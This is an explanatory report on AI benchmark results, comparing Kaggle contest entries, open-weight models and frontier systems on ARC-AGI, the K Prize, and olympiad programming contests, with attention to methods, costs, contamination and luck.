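The contest entry's 31.53% can be compared with the scores of laboratory systems and open-weight models because Kaggle's standings during the contest use the semi-private set, on which ARC Prize also tests those systems and models. Opus 5, representing the frontier, scored 90.4%, and the uncapped run of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 61.4%. The open-weight model is almost midway between the other two, 29.0 points behind Opus 5 and 29.9 points ahead of the contest entry.

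In 2024, a general open-weight model scored about 38 points below the contest winner. Now one scores about 30 points above Case and Danger's strong entry. That lead is probably overstated, because other teams may rank higher and the contest is still open. DeepSeek's model scored 46.0% even at its lowest reasoning setting. Someone who followed only the winning scores would have missed nearly all of this improvement in open models.

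### ARC-AGI-3: a test that moved from 0.4% to 62.7% in five months

A score on ARC-AGI-3 is not the share of games that a system wins. For each level, the organisers compare the system's number of actions with a human baseline, the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* sets out the rule as it stood at launch. If the baseline is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, a completed level scores

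min(1, (*h*/*a*)²)

and later levels count for more. Where the person needs 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A system that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%. Only moves that change the game count as actions, so a system can think or calculate between moves for as long as its budget allows.

At the launch on 25 March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI. The Decoder lists 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its article *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reached 0.43%, at a cost of around $10,000. In the runs behind that score, models often noticed what a single move did but failed to combine these observations into an understanding of how the game worked. They also mistook unfamiliar games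 for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves following the wrong rules.

Scores then rose quickly. Alberto gives 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, on the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on a second harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, so the software around a model can matter as much as a new generation of models.

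ARC Prize's announcement of the first milestone prizes names the winners but doesn't give their scores. It shows which open methods worked best, but doesn't include the figures needed to measure the gap between them and the frontier. A second milestone closed on 30 September.

An earlier score from the same team is a poor substitute because it was measured under different rules. Tufa Labs, the Zurich group that won the milestone, also won a preview contest in the summer of 2025, when its StochasticGoose system scored 12.58%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. That contest had only three private games and rewarded the number of levels completed. StochasticGoose worked by brute force, trying whichever actions changed the picture. Scarfe, who interviewed the team for a podcast, reports that the approach collapsed once the organisers added action efficiency to the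 scoring. Under the squared rule, a system that takes ten times as many moves as a person to find the solution gets almost no credit.

The table compares the scores by date. A dash means the comparison includes no open-weight run for that date, and dollar amounts are per task unless otherwise noted.

| Test and date | Best contest-legal entry | Best uncapped open-weight run | Best frontier system |
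|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, November 2024 to January 2025 | The ARChitects, 53.5% (MindsAI, unpublished method, 55.5%) | DeepSeek-R1, 15.8% | o3, preliminary version, 75.7%; 87.5% with 172 times the compute |
| ARC-AGI-2, 3 November 2025 | NVARC, 24.03% ($0.20) | — | GPT-5 Pro, about 18%; Berman's refinement system on Grok 4, about 29% |
| ARC-AGI-2, early December 2025 | NVARC, 24.03% ($0.20) | — | Claude Opus 4.5, 37.6% ($2.20); Poetiq on Gemini 3 Pro, 54% ($31) |
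| ARC-AGI-2, February 2026 | NVARC, 24.03% ($0.20) | — | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2, July 2026 models and the 2026 contest, still open | Case and Danger with NVARC's solver, so at least 31.53% | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, 61.4% ($0.04) | Claude Opus 5, 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3, around 30 June 2026 | The Duck, by Tufa Labs, no score announced | — | Claude Opus 4.8, 1.5%, then GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8% |
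| ARC-AGI-3, 3 September 2026 | The Duck, no score announced | — | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% ($26,098 for the whole run) |

### How NVARC got 24% from a small model

Long reasoning would not fit into a Kaggle run, so NVARC used a four-step method that did this reasoning in advance and left only fast work for the contest machine.

1. **Writing puzzles.** Larger open-weight models produced a big collection of new ARC-style puzzles. NVIDIA describes a pipeline that breaks puzzle ideas into separate concepts, builds new puzzles in stages and uses progressively stronger models as it goes.
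2. **Training a small model.** The team trained a model with four billion parameters on these puzzles. Such a model is about a thirtieth of the size of gpt-oss-120b, so it runs quickly on the contest's four L4 chips. It learns to go straight from example pairs to an answer grid without a long written argument.
3. **Training again on each hidden task.** When the notebook reaches a new puzzle, it first trains the model further on that puzzle's own examples. Researchers call this test-time training. The correct outputs for the examples are visible, so nobody needs the hidden answer.
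4. **Answering.** The adapted model proposes output grids for the test input, and the entry submits two guesses.

Step three may have only three examples to train on, and neural networks normally need thousands. The usual remedy is to make many versions of the same task. With three example pairs, the notebook can hide the output of the third, show the model the other two and train it to predict the missing grid, then repeat this with each of the others hidden. It can also rotate or mirror the puzzle, which gives eight orientations, and swap the colours, which gives over three million arrangements with ten colours. For example, if loose blocks fall to the bottom in the original puzzle, they fall to the left in every pair when the puzzle is turned on its side. The rule is still consistent, so the model gets another practice problem.

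The ARChitects used this kind of training to win in 2024. NVARC extended their entry and added components based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a seven-million-parameter network that learns ARC tasks from scratch. The ARChitects' 2025 entry, which came second, used a different type of language model that fills in a grid piece by piece and then revises it. MindsAI came third with another heavily engineered version of test-time training.

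NVARC's 24.03% is a poor measure of how well open-weight models could reason in November 2025, because the strongest ones available to the team did not answer the hidden tasks. Those models affected the score only through the practice puzzles they had written, to the extent that the small model could learn from them. The result is better evidence of how little compute a model needs to learn a new rule from a few examples, which is the skill ARC Prize set out to reward.

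### How the first ARC-AGI-3 winner plays

The Duck, Tufa Labs' milestone entry, uses a general model for reasoning during the contest. The model is Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that processes both images and text. Its weights are stored at eight bits per parameter and take up about 27 GB of graphics memory. ARC Prize's description of the entry focuses on how the model plays and doesn't mention any retraining on ARC games.

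The harness loads the current state of the game as variables in a Python session that keeps earlier results. The model reasons about the game, then writes and runs code that takes an action in it. It looks at the output and what changed in the game, then repeats the process. It can view the board as a picture or as a grid of characters, and it can use a tool to zoom in on one region.

Writing code helps under the scoring rule because a program can count the cells of a shape or check a guessed rule against earlier moves without using any actions, and it does so more reliably than a language model reading a grid. A system that can first test its ideas in Python needs fewer experiments in the game.

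A long game also produces more text than a model can hold at once. The Duck keeps its original instructions and the recent exchanges but discards the oldest messages, so it can keep playing indefinitely but may lose something it learned early in the game.

The team says its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images, and that hand-made tools lowered the score. The other two winners gave Google's Gemma-4-31B pictures of the board and asked it for one to four moves at a time. The second-place entry, Reki, added a running memory, refreshed about every ten steps, and a fixed rule for choosing sensible places to click. The third-place entry, forge, added a generator that proposed several actions and a judge that picked one, but its best-scoring version had these additions switched off.

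Both of these entries started from an ARC Prize template that used gpt-oss-120b, a text-only model. Their makers replaced it with a model about a quarter of its size that accepts images. If contest entries here indicate anything about open-weight models, they indicate the quality of the best image-reading model of around 30 billion parameters. A strong new model of that type could raise the scores without any new idea from the contestants.

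### Different tasks and very different bills

Except for the interim 2026 standings, the table compares laboratory scores on the semi-private tasks with contest scores on the private ones. Laboratories' systems usually answer through a commercial API, so the semi-private tasks pass through outside companies' servers, which ARC Prize admits carries some risk of leaks. The private tasks stay on Kaggle's machines. Leaks could raise the laboratories' scores, but nobody has shown that they raised any particular one.

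Costs differ far more than the tasks do. These are the ARC-AGI-2 figures, with each cost also given as a multiple of NVARC's:

| System | Score | Cost per task | Compared with NVARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 | one fifth |
| NVARC | 24.03% | $0.20 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | 4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | 11 times |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement | 54% | $31 | 155 times |

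Poetiq also reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 a task, 300 times NVARC's cost. Case and Danger put AlexNot's cost at $0.000035 a task, over 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. AlexNot's score was about half of NVARC's, but on a different, public set.

The 2025 costs support the contestants' case. Their winner scored 14 points below the best commercial model but spent an eleventh as much, and it is hard to know how the team would have done with $2.20 a task. That case is weaker for 2026, because DeepSeek's model is cheaper per task than NVARC and scores more than twice as high, so a shortage of money cannot account for the gap between them. Running DeepSeek's model on all 120 semi-private tasks cost about $5, while the 2025 contest allowed $50 for a run.

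The two prices are not quite comparable, though. A company that sells access to a model serves many customers at once on expensive chips, which makes each answer cheap. A Kaggle entry has a few modest chips to itself and must load the whole model onto them. An entrant who could easily afford DeepSeek's price still couldn't buy answers at that price, because the contest provides hardware rather than an account with a provider.

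In early 2026 ARC Prize judged that engineering was the main obstacle to high accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 and 2, while high accuracy at low cost still needed new scientific ideas. The DeepSeek result does not fit this view well, because a general model beat Poetiq's 54% about eight months later for less than a seven-hundredth of the cost, apparently through ordinary progress in building language models. Its score is still well below 85%, so the organisers may yet be right about the remaining gap.

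The difference in spending is even larger on ARC-AGI-3, though harder to state exactly. If the contest's single RTX Pro 6000 rents for $3 an hour and an entry uses it for twelve hours, the run costs $36. GPT-6 Astra's run cost about 700 times that. A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* limits it to runs under $10,000, and Astra's cost more than twice that. The model was cheaper to run with more reasoning because it finished the games in fewer moves. At a medium reasoning setting, it scored 38.6% for $48,090.

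Familiarity with the tests may also have raised the laboratories' scores. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompts contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours used on the public ARC website. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had seen plenty of ARC data in training, but could not tell whether Google had intended this or how much it helped. Familiarity also helped NVARC, which trained almost entirely on ARC-style puzzles. Unlike the laboratories, though, contestants have to publish what they trained on.

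The same doubt applies to Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, because Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. The Decoder notes that Opus 5 gained much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with the open-weight Kimi K3. Witness is one person's benchmark, and the tie does not show what Kimi K3 would score on ARC-AGI-3. But it suggests that open-weight models may be closer to the frontier at learning unfamiliar games than a reader would assume from the empty column in the table.

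## What do coding contests show?

Teams have tried open-weight models on two very different programming tests. The K Prize, a Kaggle contest, tests models on repairing real software, and its first winner solved 7.5% of the problems. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the yearly programming championship for school students. Research teams working outside any prize rules have reached its gold-medal line with open-weight models by generating thousands of programs for each problem. Depending on which result a reader saw, open models would seem either hopeless at programming or nearly caught up.

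### The K Prize

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, announced the prize in December 2024. He offered $1 million to the first team to score above 90% using only open-source code and open-weight models (Konwinski 2024, *Konwinski Prize*). The best entry would get at least $50,000 even if it fell short, and Kaggle would supply the computers (Albergotti 2024, *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*).

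The contest is a variation on SWE-bench, a widely used test of whether AI systems can fix faults in software. SWE-bench takes its problems from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. The system receives a project's code and an issue, a user's written report of something wrong or missing. It must write a set of changes to the code, called a patch, which counts as correct if the project's own tests then pass.

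SWE-bench publishes its problems, so a team can train on them. Even a team that avoids this probably starts from a model trained on the public GitHub pages the problems came from, which often contain the fix. To prevent this, Konwinski collected the K Prize issues only after teams had submitted their systems. This is a stronger safeguard than Kaggle's usual hidden test set, because the questions did not yet exist at the deadline.

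*K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) reports that the first round closed in March 2025 with 616 teams. In July, news outlets reported that Eduardo Rocha de Andrade had won the $50,000 prize with a score of 7.5%. *The winner of the world's first vibecoding tournament solved only 7.5%*, from the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua, quotes Konwinski calling the result a reality check for people who expect AI doctors and lawyers. The article contrasts the score with the best SWE-bench results at the time, which were 75% on SWE-bench Verified, an easier, human-checked subset, and 34% on the full set.

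Konwinski promised another phase of the K Prize, but no winning score from one seems to have appeared. The contest therefore provides only one result, from models that teams could download by March 2025. OpenAI had not yet released gpt-oss-120b, which many AIMO 3 entries used.

### Why 7.5% and 75% are not two ends of one gap

The 75% and the 34% were both top scores on SWE-bench at the same time. The choice of issues alone can evidently move a score by 41 points, and the K Prize used yet another set of issues.

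The K Prize issues were also new, whereas SWE-bench Verified had been public since August 2024. Its publisher, OpenAI, recommends a replacement in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which describes the test as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems had entered training data. Some of the 75% probably came from memorization, though it is hard to say how much.

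The laboratories also had more time. Entrants had to stop work in March 2025, whereas the 75% was the best score in July. When Albergotti wrote about the prize in December 2024, the top score on SWE-bench's website was 55%. Laboratory scores were rising by several points a month, and some of that rise came after the entrants' deadline.

The rules also differed. Systems on the SWE-bench leaderboard could use the best closed models and as much computing time as their makers would pay for, while K Prize entries had to use open weights on the hardware Kaggle provided. The K Prize may also have penalized wrong patches, which SWE-bench does not do. If so, a system that fixed 20 issues out of 100 and submitted 12 bad patches would score 8%, and a system that skipped most issues could beat a more capable one that guessed.

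Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* says that "top AI models" solved just 7.5% of the tasks. That is a mistake, because the top models were closed and could not enter. The 7.5% is the score of one eligible entry on a hard test. A frontier system could have scored 15% or 50%, and measuring the gap would require running one on the same fresh issues.

### How GenCluster reached the gold-medal line

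The olympiad is a better comparison because laboratories and open-weight teams have attempted the same problems. The 2025 IOI had six problems worth 100 points each, over two five-hour sessions. Each problem has subtasks that award part of the marks for solving easier versions. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem, sees the score each one earns, and keeps the best result on each subtask. About one contestant in twelve wins gold, which in 2025 required 438.3 of the 600 points.

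An NVIDIA group got there with gpt-oss-120b, as it had come from OpenAI, and a method called GenCluster. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, describe these steps:

1. The model makes 5,000 separate attempts at each subtask. The system throws away any program that does not compile.
2. The model writes 100 small programs that produce random test inputs, and 100 more that check whether an input obeys the problem's rules. The system keeps an input if at least 75% of the checkers accept it, and collects 100 of them.
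3. The system runs every candidate on those inputs and groups together the programs that give identical outputs. It drops any group whose programs crash or print nothing.
4. The groups play a tournament. The program with the longest written reasoning represents its group, and in each match the model compares two programs and picks the better one. Every group plays ten matches against random opponents, and the number of wins decides its rank.
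5. The system submits one program at a time from the highest-ranked groups, beginning with the last subtask, usually the hardest. It moves on once a subtask has full marks, and it stops at 50 submissions for the problem.

GenCluster scored 446.75 with 5,000 attempts per subtask and 332.27 with 50. The higher score would have placed 26th among the human contestants. It came from a single run and was only 8.5 points above the gold threshold, so a second run might have missed gold.

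Extra attempts helped little without a good way to choose among them. Picking 50 programs at random from the same pool of 5,000 gave a score of 300.10. Favouring the outputs that most programs agreed on, which is close to the AIMO teams' voting method, gave 314.22. Voting does badly here because few programs are correct on the hardest olympiad problems. The tournament was far better at finding the correct ones. For 35 of the 39 subtasks, one of its 50 highest-ranked groups contained the best program in the pool.

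The IOI's rules also helped. They allow 50 scored submissions per problem, so a system can be wrong 49 times and still get full marks, whereas an AIMO entry cannot retry a wrong answer.

With 5,000 attempts at each of 39 subtasks, GenCluster generates 195,000 programs. Samadi and colleagues estimate that this takes about 7.3 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and that the tournament takes another 7.3 billion. At 5,000 tokens a second, a generous assumption, the whole job would take one chip 34 days, whereas a notebook in the third AIMO contest had one chip for five hours.

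### The laboratories' scores and the open runs that followed

OpenAI entered the 2025 IOI's online track for AI systems. Its system scored 533.29, behind only five of the 330 human contestants, and had the same five-hour sessions and 50-submission limit as they did, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*. OpenAI used a group of general models, none trained specially for the contest. It has not disclosed how many programs the system generated before choosing what to submit. Samadi and colleagues report that OpenAI's specialised system for the 2024 IOI wrote up to 10,000 solutions per problem, so open-weight entries were not the first to generate huge numbers of candidates.

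Later open-weight models scored higher than GenCluster. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports 492 points for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, enough for tenth place, again without special training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) reports 439.28 points within 2,000 attempts and 507.66 within 5,000. That small model did worse than gpt-oss-120b on the AIMO 3 problems.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), another NVIDIA paper, measures how these models do with a single attempt. gpt-oss-120b earned 40.7% of the marks, or about 244 points. The table compares this score with those from runs with larger budgets. Nano-CC and Ultra-CC, also in the table, are models that Ficek's team trained for programming contests, and their scores are averages over five runs.

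| System on the 2025 IOI problems | Attempts | Score out of 600 (gold: 438.3) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | about 244 |
| gpt-oss-120b with GenCluster | 50 per subtask | 332.27 |
| gpt-oss-120b with GenCluster | 5,000 per subtask | 446.75 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1 | about 396 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Up to 2,000 | 439.28 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Up to 5,000 | 507.66 |
| Nano-CC (30 billion parameters) | Up to 1,000 per problem | 468 |
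| Ultra-CC (550 billion parameters) | Up to 1,000 per problem | 502 |
| OpenAI's system | Not disclosed | 533.29 |

The three gpt-oss-120b rows use identical weights. The model trails OpenAI's score by 289 points with one attempt, 201 with 50 attempts per subtask and 87 with 5,000. The one-attempt test was slightly different because the model saw a whole problem at once instead of one subtask, so the comparison between one attempt and 50 is rough. Even so, the number of attempts changes the apparent gap by about 200 points, and no number is obviously fair while OpenAI keeps its own secret.

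A better model can make up for having far fewer attempts. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored higher with one attempt than gpt-oss-120b did with 50 per subtask. But GLM-5.2 is a 2026 model, so its training data may include discussions of the 2025 problems. Ficek and colleagues removed those problems from their own training data but could not control what went into other companies' models.

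Results were similar at the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which university teams of three share a computer for five hours. The finals had 12 problems and awarded no partial marks. OpenAI's system solved all 12, one more than the best human team, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the system's first submission was correct on 11 problems and that the hardest problem took nine submissions.

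By December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had solved 10 of the 12 problems, with at most three submissions for each one it solved. Nemotron-Cascade 2 also solved 10, with up to 1,000 attempts per problem. With a single attempt per problem, gpt-oss-120b solves 45.8% of them on average, or between five and six.

Some closed models need far fewer attempts to do well. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports that Seed 2.0 Pro, a closed model from TikTok's owner ByteDance, solved 73.02% of the problems in five ICPC contests from late 2025 with eight attempts at each, reaching gold-medal level in all five contests. This pass@8 measure is less generous here than in AIMO, because an ICPC team can submit again after a mistake, which adds only 20 minutes of penalty time if the team eventually solves the problem.

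### A live run at the 2026 olympiad

Nearly all of the open-weight scores so far come from runs made after the contest, when the problems were public. To address this, Ficek's team ran its system during the 2026 IOI, before the organisers published the problems. It scored 535.4, above both the gold line of 361.12 and the best human contestant's 498.27. The run was unofficial and nobody from the IOI supervised it.

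The team's method, GenCorrect, uses the judges' scores to guide later attempts. The model writes 200 programs for a problem, and the system submits the ten that differ most from one another. The model is then given the subtasks those programs solved, along with three of the most useful programs, and writes 200 more. After four rounds, the system uses its last ten submissions on the best of 1,000 new programs, which it ranks by running them on test inputs it has generated. That makes 1,800 programs per problem and 10,800 in all, about an eighteenth of GenCluster's total.

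Feedback from the judges raised Ultra-CC's average in the 2025 tests from 343.9 after one round to 502.0 after five. To get more attempts in the live run, the team compressed the model's weights, which made it 3.7 times as fast but cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. Five repeat runs after the 2026 contest, using the standard version of the method, averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the live score was not a fluke.

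The live system worked without internet access, as a Kaggle notebook must, but it used far more hardware. The team ran up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips at once, which would come to 7,600 chip-hours if all of them ran for the ten hours of contest time. An AIMO 3 entry had five chip-hours on an older chip. The starting model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, is open, but when the paper came out NVIDIA had only announced plans to release the version that competed, so outsiders could not have repeated the run.

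Laboratories have meanwhile moved on to other contests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that OpenAI's model scored 8,300 points at an event run by the Japanese site AtCoder, while the human runner-up scored 4,300. Open models are hard to compare with that result because their makers have mostly reported IOI and ICPC scores.

### Olympiad problems and software repairs

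The GenCluster results support the view that more attempts can bring an open-weight model close to the frontier on olympiad problems. They are much weaker evidence about GitHub issues, which require a different skill, so the K Prize winner might still have fallen well short of the frontier with the same weights on 760 chips.

Yang and colleagues compare Nemotron-Cascade 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model of similar size. Nemotron-Cascade 2 reached a gold-medal score of 439.28 on the 2025 IOI, while the Qwen model scored 348.6. But Nemotron-Cascade 2 was clearly weaker at fixing real software, scoring 50.2% on SWE-bench Verified compared with Qwen's 69.2%.

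Making thousands of attempts probably also helps less with bug repairs than with contest problems. An olympiad problem states exactly which inputs are legal and what the program must output, so GenCluster can generate its own tests and group the candidate programs by their outputs. A bug report is often vague, and the project's tests for the fix stay hidden until the system has submitted a patch. A system can write its own tests, but it may misread the report and test for the wrong thing.

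In early 2026, a Qwen model small enough to run on a contest machine scored 69.2%, not far below the 75% that ITC.ua compared with the K Prize winner's score. Contamination makes both Qwen's 69.2% and the laboratories' 75% hard to trust. A better test would give a current open-weight model and a current closed one the same fresh issues, and run each with both a small and a large budget. The K Prize's first batch is now too old for that, because the next models' training data comes from GitHub, where the issues and their fixes have been available for over a year.

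## Do the entries show what small teams can reach?

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second set of ARC puzzles, describes the contest as "aimed at individual researchers and small teams". NVARC, which won the 2025 ARC Prize, had two members, and NemoSkills, which won the second AIMO contest, had seven. But all of them worked at NVIDIA, which makes the chips both contests run on, and one of them, Ivan Sorokin, was on both teams. These wins show what a few people can do, but not necessarily what they can do without a laboratory's money, which is how people often read a winning score.

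### Who enters and who wins

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes the models behind that year's leading entries. For the other contests, the table relies on accounts by the teams, their employers and the organisers. Neither Nitarach nor Nakago names the winner of AIMO 3, so its row in the table describes Sakana AI's team, which finished lower.

| Contest | Team and score | People | Training |
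|---|---|---|---|
| AIMO 1 | Numina, first, 29/50 | A team that worked with Hugging Face | Ten hours on eight H100s |
| ARC Prize 2024 | The ARChitects, first, 53.5% | Daniel Franzen, Jan Disselhoff and David Hartmann | An eight-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, trained on many altered copies of ARC puzzles |
| ARC Prize 2024 | MindsAI, 55.5%, no prize | Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, among others | A Salesforce model, trained on public and synthetic puzzles |
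| AIMO 2 | NemoSkills, first, 34/50 | Seven NVIDIA employees | Eight passes over 2.2 million solutions |
| ARC Prize 2025 | NVARC, first, 24.03% | Two NVIDIA employees | A four-billion-parameter model, trained on puzzles that larger models wrote |
| AIMO 3 | Sakana AI's team, 41.5/50 | Staff of a Japanese AI company | Four machines with eight GPUs each, about 10 billion tokens |

The NemoSkills win came out of research that NVIDIA was already funding. Team member Igor Gitman said they would be working on mathematical reasoning even without the contest. Team members in the United States submitted the entry each evening, and colleagues in Armenia, Finland, Germany and Northern Ireland took over when they woke up. NVIDIA reports that it later built the team's speed-ups into its own software, used some of the data and methods to train another model, and gave the $262,144 prize to its charitable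 foundation. An outsider cannot estimate the budget for an entry like that. The staff were also unusually good at contests. Sorokin earned the title of Kaggle Grandmaster, which just over 350 of the site's 23 million users hold, and his teammate Christof Henkel returned to first place in Kaggle's world ranking.

Individuals did well in 2024. Guillermo Barbadillo and Agnis Liukis each scored 40% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, 13.5 points behind the ARChitects. Barbadillo fine-tuned a language model with only half a billion parameters and combined it with program search. Liukis used brute-force program search, which does not require training a model.

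Barbadillo entered again in 2025 and came fifth with 6.53%, about a quarter of the winner's score, compared with three-quarters the year before. ARC-AGI-2 is harder, which may have widened the gaps between scores, and one entrant is weak evidence. But the competition had also changed. In 2024, Chollet and colleagues heard from seven well-funded start-ups that had shifted their priorities to ARC-AGI, and several large companies had started internal projects. The first Kaggle contest on these puzzles, in 2020, drew 913 teams with a $20,000 prize pool, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The 2024 contest offered more than fifty times as much money and drew 1,430 teams.

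### What training costs

No contest caps training compute, so a company should have its largest advantage over a student in training. But Numina, the first AIMO winner, did not need a large training budget. Its final run took ten hours on eight H100s, or 80 chip-hours. At $3 an hour per H100, that is $240, which a student could plausibly have paid. That figure excludes failed experiments and the GPT-4 queries that helped produce the training solutions.

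NemoSkills spent much more on data. Moshkov and colleagues generated 5.2 million written solutions and discarded about two million, mostly for reaching the wrong answer. Each solution could be up to 16,384 tokens long. If all of them had been that long, they would have totaled 85 billion tokens and cost $85,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. The real total was lower because many solutions were shorter, but this estimate excludes training and the solutions that used Python code.

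A small team no longer has to pay that cost, because NVIDIA offers both the dataset and the exact 14-billion-parameter model from the winning notebook for download.

Some researchers have gotten results with almost no training budget. ARC Prize gave its third-place paper award in 2025 to Liao and Gu for CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters. It starts from random values for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes on an NVIDIA RTX 4070, a graphics card sold for gaming. It solved at least 20% of ARC-AGI-1, which matches the 2020 contest winner, and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. The 4% is close to Barbadillo's fifth-place score, although the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles. At 20 minutes a puzzle, one such card would need 80 hours to work through the contest's 240 hidden tasks, and entries are allowed 12 hours.

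Hobbyists train large models too. An AIMO 2 contestant's blog post, *improving deepseek r1*, describes the work as "a side hobby project" with several teammates. The team experimented with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a problem and adjusts the model towards the better ones.

Sakana AI's experience in AIMO 3 suggests that training helps less when the starting model is already strong. Nakago reported in a talk that models of about 20 billion parameters were easy to improve, while those above 100 billion were very difficult to improve with the mathematics data available to researchers. Nakago described this as a gap between the leading laboratories and the research community.

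A likely reason is that distillation works best with a stronger teacher. DeepSeek-R1 was much stronger than a 14-billion-parameter student, but gpt-oss-120b is probably about as good at these problems as the models that generated most of the public data. Sakana's team therefore used newer open-weight models to generate new solutions, which brought the small gain already described, and also tried reinforcement learning.

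Sakana's entry finished with 41.5, below the 42 that Nitarach scored on the public problems using the same model without additional training. The two scores come from different problem sets, so they don't show that Sakana's training was wasted, but its 32 GPUs gave it no obvious lead over an individual with a notebook.

### How copying spreads a method

Nitarach also started from someone else's work. Kaggle lets contestants publish their notebooks during a contest, and anyone can copy one, change a few lines and submit it. Nitarach built on the system of a user called nihilisticneuralnet, whose notebook was the best-scoring public one in AIMO 3 and had "44/50" in its title. Nitarach's version averaged 39.3 and never scored above 42. The 44 was probably a lucky run, though Nitarach's changes may have lowered the score by a point or two.

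Most of a copied notebook's score comes from the model it runs. When Nitarach replaced gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b and kept everything else the same, the average score fell from 39.3 to 31.0. One of the three runs behind the lower average came from another contestant's public notebook and scored 30. Two other open-weight models, one from NVIDIA and one from Alibaba, scored 23 each, although the NVIDIA model had time for only three attempts per problem instead of eight. No change to the prompt made nearly as much difference. An individual's result in AIMO 3 therefore depended heavily on OpenAI's decision to release a model that just fitted on the contest's chip.

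Copying also makes it hard for contestants to tell whether they have improved anything. *Solving International Mathematical Olympiad with GPT-OSS-120B (AIMO3)*, by an individual developer, reports solving 10 out of 10 IMO-style problems. Nitarach's untrained system also solved 10 out of 10 practice problems, and the gpt-oss-20b version solved 9, though it scored eight points lower in the contest.

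In its announcement of the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prizes, ARC Prize tells newcomers that the fastest way to start is to copy an official template or one of the winning entries. The second- and third-place entries began that way, and one person, Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, made the third-place entry.

Methods also spread from one year to the next. MindsAI began training models on each puzzle's own examples in 2023 and never published its 2024 version, but other teams developed their own versions. According to Chollet and colleagues, by the end of 2024 no system that predicted grids directly without this step had scored above 11%. The ARChitects published their version, and NVARC built on it the following year, beating the ARChitects' new entry by 7.5 percentage points, or nine puzzles out of 120. The publication requirement had helped a company's specialists overtake the small team that did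 the earlier work. Case and Danger later benefited in the same way when they added their program search to NVARC's published solver.

### The winner and the rest of the field

When many teams submit nearly the same notebook, the winner's score depends partly on how many teams there are. Nitarach's 21 runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems. If 200 teams each submitted that system once and the scores followed a normal distribution, half the teams would get 39 or less, about eleven would reach 42, and the best would be expected to score about 44. The winner would score five problems more than the typical team with the same system. Averaging two runs, as AIMO 3 did for its final ranking, would reduce that lead to a little over three.

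Nakago gave a similar illustration for a riskier strategy, in which an entry uses its time aggressively and hopes for luck on the hard problems. If 200 contestants tried it, about four would reach 45, and a steadier system with a higher average would have almost no chance of winning. Nakago compared this with a Kaggle contest on predicting basketball results, where winning entries usually include a deliberate bet on one team. The number of teams clustered near the top of AIMO 3 may have been higher or lower than this example suggests, but according to the talk, luck decided much of the final order.

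In the 2025 ARC Prize, by contrast, no public notebook had brought the other teams close to the leaders' scores. NVARC's 24% was nearly four times Barbadillo's score in fifth place, and all but four of the 1,455 teams scored 6.53% or less. Reporting 24% as what small teams could do on ARC-AGI-2 would have been misleading, because it came from two specialists at one company and most teams scored a quarter of that or less.

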